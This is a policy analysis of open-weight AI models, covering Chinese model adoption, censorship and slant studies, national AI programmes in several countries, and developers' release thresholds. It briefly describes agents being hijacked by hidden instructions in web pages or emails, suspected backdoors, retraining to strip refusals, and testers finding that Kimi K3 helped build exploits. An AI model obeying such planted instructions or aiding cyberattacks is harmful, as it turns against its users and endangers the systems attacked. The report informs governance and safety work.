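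Very small models, with under 1 billion parameters, account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, while models with over 100 billion account for 1%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

The Chinese lead is much less clear among large models. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with what is normal for its size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the normal number, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 had fewer than normal. But The AI Wire reports that most American open releases with over 100 billion parameters in 2026 are adaptations of Chinese models.

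### Use in scientific research

Published papers show who uses a model and for what. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21.3 million papers for the names of language models, then used a classifier to remove those that mentioned a model but whose authors had not used one in their research. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. The classifier agreed with its training labels 89% of the time.

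Papers that used only one model family are the best evidence of which models researchers prefer, because a study that compares models will include rivals regardless of preference. In the first half of 2026, 44% of these single-family papers used an open-weight model. 22% used Qwen, and 8.6% used Meta's Llama, down from 12% a year earlier.

The table gives the estimated chance that a single-family paper used a Chinese open-weight model, adjusted for research field. Dunivin looked only at each paper's first and last authors.

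| Authors' link to China | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Works at a Chinese institution | 2.2% | 37.1% |
| Has a Chinese name but works elsewhere | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| None found | 0.3% | 9.2% |

Much of the growth therefore happened inside China, where it brings no foreign influence. Use by scientists with no apparent link to China also grew quickly, but in 2026 they were still twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese open-weight model (18.5%) as a Chinese one. Chinese institutions preferred Chinese models in particular, since they used other open-weight models slightly less than everyone else did.

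The split by country is uncertain because Dunivin could find where the authors worked for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. The study also can't separate the effects of price, quality, language and access on researchers' choices.

### Censored and slanted answers

Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to undermine national unity. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. None of the non-Chinese models refused more than 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the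 imprisoned Nobel peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot explain all of it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the rest.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek's R1 also censors itself when people run it on their own machines, so this censorship does not come only from filters on the developer's servers. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and three other models did not classify as harmful. R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of these cases. In the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. Because the collection contains only prompts that R1 censored, it does not show how often an ordinary user would encounter the censorship.

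Foreign users of Chinese open models may see little of the Chinese Communist Party's messaging or censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model repeated about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. That would make it a poor tool for Beijing to use to persuade people in Mexico or Egypt.

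### Whether adaptation removes the slant

People who adapt a model can remove its refusals more easily than its opinions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that retrained R1 on factual answers to questions it used to avoid. The retrained models refused less often and kept R1's reasoning ability.

In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that someone had altered to remove its refusals. It answered every question about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown but still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, whether asked in English, simplified Chinese or traditional Chinese. Ko also scored the models' views on pairs of opposing statements, from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taiwan's. Adding four sentences of instructions raised the altered Qwen's score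 to between 0.93 and 0.97, so a company that notices the slant can correct most of it with little effort.

An American model had a similar slant. When Ko asked Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, it gave "yes" a 91% probability in the simplified characters used in mainland China, but 6% for the same sentence in the traditional characters used in Taiwan. A likely reason is the text models learn from. In 740,000 web documents, passages about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters. Nvidia also trained Bolt partly on data generated with Chinese models, so the cause is not certain. But if web text is responsible, Beijing can influence foreign models through what it lets people publish in Chinese, without anyone releasing weights.

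Findings differ on whether the slant survives distillation. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's answered that the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), however, says R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it. The training examples may explain the difference, since CTGT designed its model for financial work. CTGT tested only one pair of models, so a company that distils a Chinese model would have to check its own model for the slant.

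### Security flaws

Chinese models may also create security problems for companies that build on them. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found DeepSeek's far easier to hijack, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. An AI agent is hijacked when it reads a web page or email containing hidden instructions and obeys them instead of its user. This endangers users but gives China no special power over them, because any criminal can write the hidden instructions.

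A deliberate backdoor would be different, since only its maker would know how to trigger it. American officials worry that Chinese models contain backdoors that could send out users' data, but Albergotti writes that no solid evidence has ever supported this. A backdoor would also be a risky form of influence, because if researchers found one, foreign customers would have good reason to abandon every Chinese model.

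### How users become dependent

Ecosystem lock-in means depending so heavily on one supplier's models, tools or cloud that switching is difficult. Open weights cause little lock-in, because the supplier cannot take back a downloaded copy. By contrast, a ban in the summer of 2026 briefly stopped people outside the United States from using Anthropic's closed Fable 5, as Rai notes. A foreign government worried about losing access therefore faces more risk from a closed American model than from a Chinese one it has already downloaded.

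Users still depend on the supplier for updates. A downloaded model keeps working, but it falls behind newer models within months, and few countries can train a replacement. If Alibaba stopped releasing new models, Qwen's users would have to find another source.

Programmers who build on an open model also acquire skills that may not carry over to another model. In a variant of Xu and colleagues' analysis, customers can reuse this experience elsewhere, which makes it harder for the developer to keep those customers. The history of Llama suggests that much of the experience carries over. Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. On OpenRouter, its share of traffic to the ten most-used open models fell from 37.4% to zero in a year. If programmers could leave Llama that quickly, they could probably leave Qwen too. Foster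 (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, adds that working with open models can teach companies enough to compete with the suppliers.

A hosting provider is harder to leave, because a customer may have to move its data and rebuild the systems around the model. Alibaba sells Qwen through its cloud in Southeast Asia and Africa. Computer Weekly reports that the Indonesian technology company GoTo has moved half its computing infrastructure to Alibaba Cloud. Nothing suggests that free Qwen weights were the reason. Foreign customers who rent Qwen from an American cloud, or run it themselves, avoid depending on Alibaba's cloud.

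For now, hardware is the weakest source of dependence on China, because a foreign user can adopt Qwen without buying anything Chinese. Chinese developers increasingly prepare their models for Chinese chips, but Hugging Face says most open models are still optimised for Nvidia's.

### Singapore's SEA-LION

Singapore's choice of a Chinese model is an example of these kinds of dependence. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. SEA-LION is part of a S$70 million government project and does not try to compete at the frontier, according to a minister's speech, *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025).

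According to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), AI Singapore released a model in November 2025 based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B instead of one of Meta's models. Alibaba had trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens covering 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba and AI Singapore then trained it further on 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. Alibaba provided technical support, while AI Singapore supplied regional data and tested the result. The new model ranked first among open models with under 200 billion parameters on a Southeast Asian benchmark.

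AI Singapore's additional training of Qwen used only about 0.3% as many tokens as Alibaba's original training. Almost everything the model learned therefore came from data Alibaba chose, and any slant in Qwen could survive unless AI Singapore looked for it. But with so little additional training, adapting another base model of this size would cost very little compared with training one from scratch, so Singapore can switch as long as somebody publishes a good alternative.

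AI Singapore has avoided relying on a single base model. SEA-LION has versions built on four, including Llama, Google's Gemma and Qwen, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. Alibaba Cloud says the Qwen version runs on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, so its users don't need Alibaba's computers. Alibaba gained publicity and a working relationship with a foreign government's AI team, which could help it sell cloud services in the region, but it did not gain the power to switch off SEA-LION.

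### How Washington and Beijing describe the contest

American and Chinese officials agree that the spread of Chinese models matters, but they describe it very differently. In the table, the American account comes from CAISI's tests and the concerns that officials expressed to CTGT, and the Chinese account comes from Xi's July speech and the state newspaper China Daily.

| Question | American officials | Chinese officials and state media |
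|---|---|---|
| What do foreign users get? | Censored answers and weaker security | Free models that they can adapt to their own languages and industries |
| What does wide adoption mean? | A possible risk to developers, consumers and national security | Growing Chinese reach and a challenge to American dominance |
| What could happen in the long run? | Societies that use the models drift towards Beijing's view of the world | Countries share technology and develop together |

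Test results support the American account's claims about security and censorship, both of which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists as possible dangers. The account's long-run prediction is much weaker, because Kimi K2 Thinking rarely repeated Party talking points in languages other than Chinese and users can easily change a model's answers. Some American business leaders reject the alarm. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said people should use excellent open-source models, according to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), though Nvidia also profits when people buy chips to run them.

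The Chinese account is right that foreign users benefit, as Singapore did, but it presents sharing as generosity, while Chinese newspapers count foreign adoption as a win for China. China Daily (2025) described the SEA-LION release as a significant expansion of China's open-source models on the global stage. Little public evidence supports either side's larger claim that adopting a model changes how a country treats China.

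### What stopping would cost in influence

A country has to keep publishing open models to keep whatever influence they bring. According to Hugging Face, engagement with a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, and developers that stop improving their models tend to lose share quickly. Llama's decline is the clearest example. If China stopped publishing models altogether, American, European or Korean developers could take over much of its position within a year or two.

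China would lose much less influence by stopping only the most dangerous releases. Small models account for most downloads, and Alibaba's small models account for much of China's lead. SEA-LION's base model, for example, had 32 billion parameters. China could withhold a flagship that had passed a dangerous capability threshold and keep nearly all of these users, as long as the smaller models stayed good and did not reach the threshold themselves.

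A government that stopped releasing its flagship models openly would lose mostly fame. The AI Wire reports that only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked on Hugging Face in August 2026. Large new models attract the attention, while older, small ones get most of the use. A government that wants admiration for its technology therefore has a stronger reason to keep its flagships open than one that wants foreign companies to depend on it.

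A disaster caused with an open model could hurt a country's reputation more than releasing the model helped it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a flagship model adds 10 points to China's standing abroad, and that an attack traced to the model would subtract 500. Publishing then lowers China's expected standing if the chance of a traced attack is above 2%. If investigators could trace only one attack in four, the chance of an attack would have to be above 8%. When attacks are hard to trace, a dangerous release therefore looks safer to a government that cares mainly about its reputation.

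A developer would take even less of this loss into account than the government would. After an attack with Moonshot's model, foreign customers might also drop Qwen and DeepSeek, but Moonshot would not bear its rivals' losses. A Chinese government that valued influence abroad could therefore have good reason to stop a release that the company wanted.

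## National AI programmes outside China

Governments outside China also have a political interest in open models. By late 2026, developers with public money or state investment had published model weights in France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, India and Switzerland, and the American government was encouraging American companies to do the same. If one of these developers builds a dangerous model, the decision to publish it will depend partly on ministries and universities, whose motives differ from a start-up's.

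### Why governments pay for open models

These governments want AI that they can run and change without a foreign supplier's consent, usually called sovereign AI. A ministry that runs a model on its own machines keeps tax and medical records in the country. It can also have the model trained on the country's languages, which American and Chinese companies have little commercial reason to cover well. No foreign government can cut off its access, as a ban briefly did to foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5.

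Prestige matters as well. The South Korean press calls the country's competing developers the "national team" of AI, as in the headline *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026).

Another reason for releasing model weights is the principle that the public should be able to use what it has paid for. Since 2024, Swiss law has required federal agencies to publish the source code of software they develop, unless security concerns or other people's rights prevent it. The law covers agencies' software, not universities' AI models, but its security exception is a useful precedent for requiring openness while still allowing something dangerous to be withheld.

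Supporters also expect economic benefits. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national income in the long run, though they found few studies of open-weight models themselves.

Like China, these governments could achieve most of their aims without publishing model weights, by sharing them with ministries, hospitals and universities under contract. It is harder to gain prestige that way, or to honour the principle that publicly funded work should be available to the public, so these two motives are the most likely to keep a programme publishing after its models become dangerous.

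### France's Mistral

Mistral is the closest thing Europe has to a national champion, meaning a company that a government supports as its country's main developer in a field. Most of its funding is private, but the French public investment bank Bpifrance is a shareholder. Mistral doesn't appear to be obliged to publish its models. It publishes them because it sells to companies and governments that want the control that comes from running and customising a model themselves.

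Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The training covered more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time.

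Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and set aside about three weeks for developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities to test it. It released the weights at the end of the month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral was more cautious than most open-weight developers, but the release probably did not depend on the test results. The company had announced the release date before testing began, and it does not seem to have named a result that would have stopped the release.

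Mistral also kept training the model during the three-week test period. By its own figures, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28% to 41% in that time. The public therefore received a considerably stronger model than the one the testers first saw.

Mistral reports that the final version refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate among the open models it compared. This is weak evidence of safety, because Kimi K3 refused 94% of the same requests and its safeguards still stopped none of the attack tasks in the joint British and American test. The requests also came from public collections of harmful prompts, and a competent attacker would word a request differently.

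Mistral's licensing has become more restrictive. The company released Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but without information about its training data, according to the model's entry in the European Open Source AI Index. Franzen expected its successor, Large 4, to have a custom licence written by Mistral.

### South Korea's competition

South Korea began its national model project in June 2025. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) gives the target as at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The state mainly provides computing power, using Nvidia's B200 chips, and eliminates teams in stages. It has favoured open release but does not seem to have set one rule for what every team must publish. The three teams still in the competition, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage,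 all published the weights of their first-round models.

The fourth team in the second round was a start-up, Motif Technologies. The science ministry published the marks in August 2026 after Motif asked for them, according to *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026).

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
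| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best benchmark score but lost because experts and users liked its model least. None of the three scoring categories is a test for dangerous capabilities. The experts may have considered safety, but a test for dangerous capabilities has to be able to stop a release by itself, and when points are added together, a team can make up for a bad safety mark elsewhere.

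The ministry has already made independence a pass-or-fail condition. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, whose model contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen, for not being independent enough. If the ministry can check where a model's components came from, it could also require a test of the model's hacking ability. The lack of such a test therefore has more to do with the programme's priorities than with limits on what the ministry can require.

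The remaining teams are building larger models. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in the previous version. LG's research co-head, 임우형, told 안 and 서 that small models alone could not close the gap with the big foreign companies. The government plans to give all three teams more chips and was discussing a new kind of support for a top-level model, according to 안 (2026) in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*.

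The government is now turning that support into a separate programme. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the competition will choose two finalists in February 2027, and that a frontier AI programme will start in March with 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3 billion). It is unclear how the government will divide the work between the competition and the new programme. Nam reports that officials are reviewing whether to hold the competition's final evaluation at all, although the science minister said it would continue.

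### The Emirates, India and Switzerland

The United Arab Emirates started releasing open models earlier than most countries. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, published Falcon 40B in May 2023. The model's first licence required royalties from successful commercial users, but the institute dropped that requirement within days. Falcon 180B followed in September and briefly led public rankings of open models. In 2024 the institute announced $300 million for a foundation to support open-source AI.

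A state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, makes a second model family, K2, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The university built K2 Think, released in September 2025, on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so the model gave the UAE little independence from Chinese suppliers. Three months later the university released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch.

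India supports its AI developers mostly by providing computing power. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Sarvam AI, the first company chosen to build a national model, received access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. In early 2026 Sarvam published the weights of a 105-billion-parameter model for Indian languages.

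Switzerland has gone furthest in openness. Its Swiss AI programme, with over 20 million francs and more than 10 million hours of chip time, produced Apertus, which two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages. Outsiders can therefore check what the model learned from. They can also repeat the method with more computing power, which would be a risk if a fully open project ever discovered how to build something dangerous.

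All of these models were well behind the frontier when they were released. Kimi K3 has about 27 times as many parameters as Sarvam's model, and although size is a crude guide to ability, a gap that large usually matters. None of the three countries seems to have required models to pass a test for dangerous capabilities before release. Such a test would probably have found little in models at this level, but the same programmes will go on to fund stronger ones.

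### The United States

American policy changed direction in 2025. In January, President Trump cancelled President Biden's order requiring developers of advanced AI to report on their models' safety. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, said open models have geostrategic value because they could become the standard in parts of business and research worldwide. It called for leading open models "founded on American values".

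The plan encouraged open models more than it funded them. It let developers choose between open and closed release, and proposed easier access to computing power for researchers and start-ups and help for small businesses that adopt open models. It also assigned CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, but did not make their release depend on the results.

Some American public funding is specifically for open models. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to a project to build fully open models for scientists. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, leads the project.

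Amazon received no such grant for Ergo, which it presented on 1 December 2026 as an alternative to Chinese models. Amazon's AI chief, Matt Wood, told Fried (2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*) that the market lacked a capable open model from "a trusted, U.S. based organization". Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, and Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens to run it. Fried points out that Amazon can give the model away and still earn money by running it, so it would have had a reason to release Ergo even if Washington had no view on open models. Nvidia, Meta, Reflection and the start-up Arcee AI also offer American open-weight models.

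### Why one country's release invites another's

American officials fear losing influence if foreign companies and universities build on Chinese models, so they want an American model that is just as easy to adopt. A good American open model then threatens China's influence, which gives Beijing the same reason to welcome a stronger Chinese one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead both countries to publish something that neither wants published. Suppose a country that publishes a frontier model alone gains 30 in influence and its rival loses 30. If both publish, the gains and losses cancel out. The first release causes harm of 20 in each country, and the second adds only 5, because criminals already have a comparable model. The table gives the American result first and the Chinese second.

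| | China publishes | China withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **United States publishes** | −25, −25 | 10, −50 |
| **United States withholds** | −50, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each country does better by publishing, whatever the other does. Publishing brings 10 instead of 0 if the rival withholds, and −25 instead of −50 if the rival publishes. Both therefore publish and get −25, although each would have got 0 if both had withheld.

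In this example, greater danger deters only the first release. If that release caused harm of 35 in each country instead of 20, a country publishing alone would get 30 − 35 = −5, so neither would want to go first. But once one had published, the other would get −40 by following and −65 by holding back. The decision to follow depends on the extra harm from the second release, which stays small however dangerous the first was. A government might therefore be too cautious to publish first but still follow another country's mistaken release within weeks.

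The table simplifies the real contest. Governments outside China mostly don't decide which models developers publish; they can only raise or lower what a developer gains by publishing. A country can also respond to a rival's release of a dangerous flagship model by releasing good small models, and still keep much of its influence.

The evidence that the American and Chinese governments were responding to each other is suggestive at best. The American plan came six months after DeepSeek's R1 had made Chinese open models famous, and its wording about values and world standards is consistent with a response to them. China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the American one, but it did so at an annual conference with a fixed date, so the timing does not show that Beijing was replying.

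Other governments favour openness even though they are not responding to a rival. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public in a declaration that the United States and Britain did not sign. Özcan and colleagues note that the declaration did not distinguish advanced models from other kinds of AI. It therefore gives countries no guidance on where openness should stop.

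### How much these programmes matter at dangerous levels

Commey's reasoning about substitutes implies that a national model that is weaker than others adds little danger today, because anyone who could run Apertus for a harmful purpose could download a stronger Chinese model instead.

Ergo and Mistral Large 4 are closer to the models that worried governments. Amazon tested both alongside rival models when it released Ergo. The first column of scores comes from private software engineering tasks that Amazon keeps out of Ergo's training data.

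| Model | Weights | Amazon's private tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | open | 39.4 | 30.1 | 59.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 44.3 | 36.9 | 69.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 58.6 | 63.3 | 77.9 |
| Ergo | open | 65.4 | 46.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | closed | 55.3 | 13.1 | 69.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 85.3 | 65.2 | 71.3 |

Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on all three tests, and GPT-5.5 was one of the two closed models whose hacking abilities alarmed governments in the spring. Amazon sometimes reports lower scores for other companies' models than those companies do. It measured Mistral Large 4 at 30.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Mistral announced 41%. The tests also measure programming rather than hacking, but programming skill helps with hacking, so a model can trail the frontier by a wide margin on some tests and still have abilities that counted as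 dangerous a few months earlier.

Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 51% on an Artificial Analysis index of how well a model finds, reproduces and repairs software flaws. Kimi K3 scored 41% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 57%. Mistral presents this as help for defenders, though attackers also need to find and reproduce flaws. Since DeepSeek's model is free to download and scored higher, Large 4 probably added little to what attackers could already do.

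That reassurance depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish, so national programmes matter most if everyone else shows restraint. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all kept their next flagships closed for safety reasons, the strongest models anyone could download would be American and European. Each new release from Amazon or Mistral would then add much more danger than it does now, and might within months make public the same capability that the Chinese companies had withheld.

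The most worrying case is a state-funded developer that catches up with the leading models while still committed to releasing its own openly. Mistral already describes its goal as "building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly". South Korea's 95% target raises the same concern, because a model that reached it would rival closed systems that their developers sell only with filters and monitoring. If a funding agreement also required publication, the developer would need the funder's permission to withhold a model it considered dangerous.

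This is unlikely soon for most countries because they lack the money. Even if South Korea spent its whole 4.7 trillion won in one year, it would spend only about 1% of what the four largest American technology companies spent on AI in 2025. Amazon doesn't have this limit, and its progress shows how quickly a rich latecomer can advance. Wood told Fried that the company began building the process that produced Ergo about 11 months before the launch. Ergo came first or second among the open models on all seven coding benchmarks that Amazon reported.

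### Whether public owners would stop sooner

Public owners would arguably withhold a dangerous model more readily than a start-up would. A university loses little by waiting, because it does not need a famous release to attract investors. Ministers answer to parliament, where the opposition could ask why taxpayers had paid for a hacking tool. A government can also ask its own security agencies to test a model, and it pays part of the cost of attacks on hospitals and power stations.

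That last advantage is smaller than it looks for small countries. If harm from a release falls on countries in proportion to their population, and each government counts only the harm at home, South Korea would count about 0.6% of the total and Switzerland 0.1%. In the worked example, a developer publishes if it bears less than 4% of the harm, so both countries would publish. The United States, with slightly over 4%, would be close to the limit, and India, with nearly 18%, would withhold. Once a rival has published an equivalent model, the limit rises to 20%, and even India would publish.

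The harm from misused models depends more on where computers and wealth are concentrated than on where people live, and a small country would have to answer to its allies if its model were used in an attack. Still, accountability to a national parliament mainly protects that country's voters.

Public owners also face pressure to publish their models. Legislators who approved a large budget for a national model want companies and schools to use it, and a model kept inside a ministry looks like a waste of money. South Korea's experience suggests that governments reconsider these projects quickly. Within 16 months of starting its competition, the government had removed several teams, questioned the project's design and planned a second one. But the reasons it gave concerned independence, usefulness and the distance to the frontier. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee,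 2026) describes the removal of Motif despite its strong results on global benchmarks, so officials were willing to drop a capable developer. No government has yet had to drop a developer because its model was dangerous.

A parliament can object to a danger only if somebody has measured it. A funding contract could make publication the default, but require a test for dangerous capabilities first and name a body that can refuse publication. Such a clause places almost no burden on a developer while its models are weak, and South Korea still has time to write one before its frontier programme begins in March 2027.

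## Which open-weight developers have release thresholds, and how those work

A test for dangerous capabilities can stop a release only if the developer runs it before publishing the weights and has decided in advance which results would be unacceptable. Several open-weight developers test before they publish, but very few have said publicly what result would make them withhold the weights.

### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

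SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The table uses figures from China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites Reuters. The two middle rows follow from the others by subtraction.

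| What the company published | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that model, only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety information, but no result for that particular model | 13 | 1.5% |
| Nothing about safety | 813 | 94.9% |

The companies may have run tests they did not publish. The count also weights every release equally. Each company released about 95 models on average, so most of them must have been small models, variants of one another, or early models that could not have done much harm. A count of flagship models since 2025 would better show how developers treat dangerous models, and the results could look better or worse.

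The timing of the results is still a bad sign, because only nine of the 31 models with a published result had one by launch day. A result that arrives after the weights are public is too late to affect the release. When a company publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested its model and was satisfied, ignored an alarming result, or never tested.

### Promises and grades

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to publish a safety framework explaining those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. A few more companies signed later, including MiniMax. The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them.

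Independent organisations have also graded some developers. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives them letter grades for safety practices, and Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them out of 100 for disclosing information. The grades in the table are from December 2025, a year before DeepSeek published its policy.

| Developer | Signed the Seoul commitments | Has published its own thresholds | Future of Life Institute grade | Stanford transparency score |
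|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | no | yes, in December 2026 | D | 32 |
| Alibaba | no | apparently not | D− | 26 |
| Moonshot | no | apparently not | not graded | not graded |
| Z.ai | yes | apparently not, but it co-wrote a guide for open-weight developers | D | not graded |
| MiniMax | yes, later | apparently not | not graded | not graded |
| Mistral | yes | apparently not | not graded | 18 |
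| Amazon | yes | yes, in February 2025 | not graded | 39 |

Whether a company signed the commitments is a poor predictor of whether it later set release thresholds. Z.ai, MiniMax and Mistral signed but do not seem to have published their own thresholds, while DeepSeek, which did not sign, now has the most specific rule for open weights.

The transparency score is an even weaker guide to how a company would handle a dangerous model. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for example, gives DeepSeek no points on explaining how it acquires training data, although the company had said that it trained one model on web pages and e-books. A company could earn more points by describing its data fully and still release a model that helps criminals. There was little to grade on release rules before the new policy. The MIT AI Agent Index's *DeepSeek-V3* entry lists the model's safety policies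 as "Unknown".

Amazon's framework sets thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, and for automated AI research. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that passes one of them unless appropriate safeguards are in place. This promise is clear for a model Amazon hosts but harder to apply to Ergo, because the framework does not seem to specify which safeguards would be enough for a model anyone can download.

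### What rule Moonshot applied to Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers published their assessment of the model on 23 July, according to *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026). They found that the model would help build exploits and carry out attacks. Moonshot published the weights four days later, on schedule.

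Moonshot does not appear to have published any threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what rule it applied, if any. It may have had a private limit that Kimi K3 did not reach. It could reasonably have defended the release by pointing out that the model completed its simulated attack in only one of ten runs, on a network with no defenders, and was well behind the best closed models. It would have been harder to argue that Kimi K3 added nothing to what criminals could already download, because the testers had just found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models.

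Moonshot had no published rule requiring it to give its reasons. If it had promised to withhold models with certain abilities, it would have had to explain why Kimi K3 did not have them. Instead, it only had to keep to a date it had announced before the results came out.

The testers had little time as well. They called their assessment preliminary, and UK AISI planned to run its fuller set of hacking tests on Kimi K3 only once the weights were public. Defenders could learn from those tests what to expect, but the results would come too late to affect the release. *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk podcast about what a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would mean, discussed whether Beijing had any mechanism to catch such a model before its weights were out. Beijing did not visibly use one in July. Since October the commerce ministry has required registration, which would at least give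 officials notice.

Z.ai and Mistral were more careful than Moonshot, since both let outsiders test a model before publishing its weights. But neither seems to have said which test result would have stopped the release. Without a threshold, a company can wait until it sees the results to decide how much danger it will accept, and by then it has the most to lose by delaying the release.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

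DeepSeek is the exception among the Chinese developers. On 3 December 2026 it posted a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, the risk that a very capable model causes large-scale harm. According to ChinaTechNews, others have described the policy as China's first frontier risk policy specifically for open weights. Guancha (观察者网) reported that the summary was gone from the website a day later. It is unclear whether DeepSeek withdrew the policy, was revising it, or had moved the file.

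DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The company has to approve publishing a model's weights separately from offering the model on its own website and API, so a model can be approved for one and rejected for the other.

DeepSeek must test a model in all four domains before publishing its weights. It must run these tests without the filters on its servers, because downloaded copies of the model will not have those filters.

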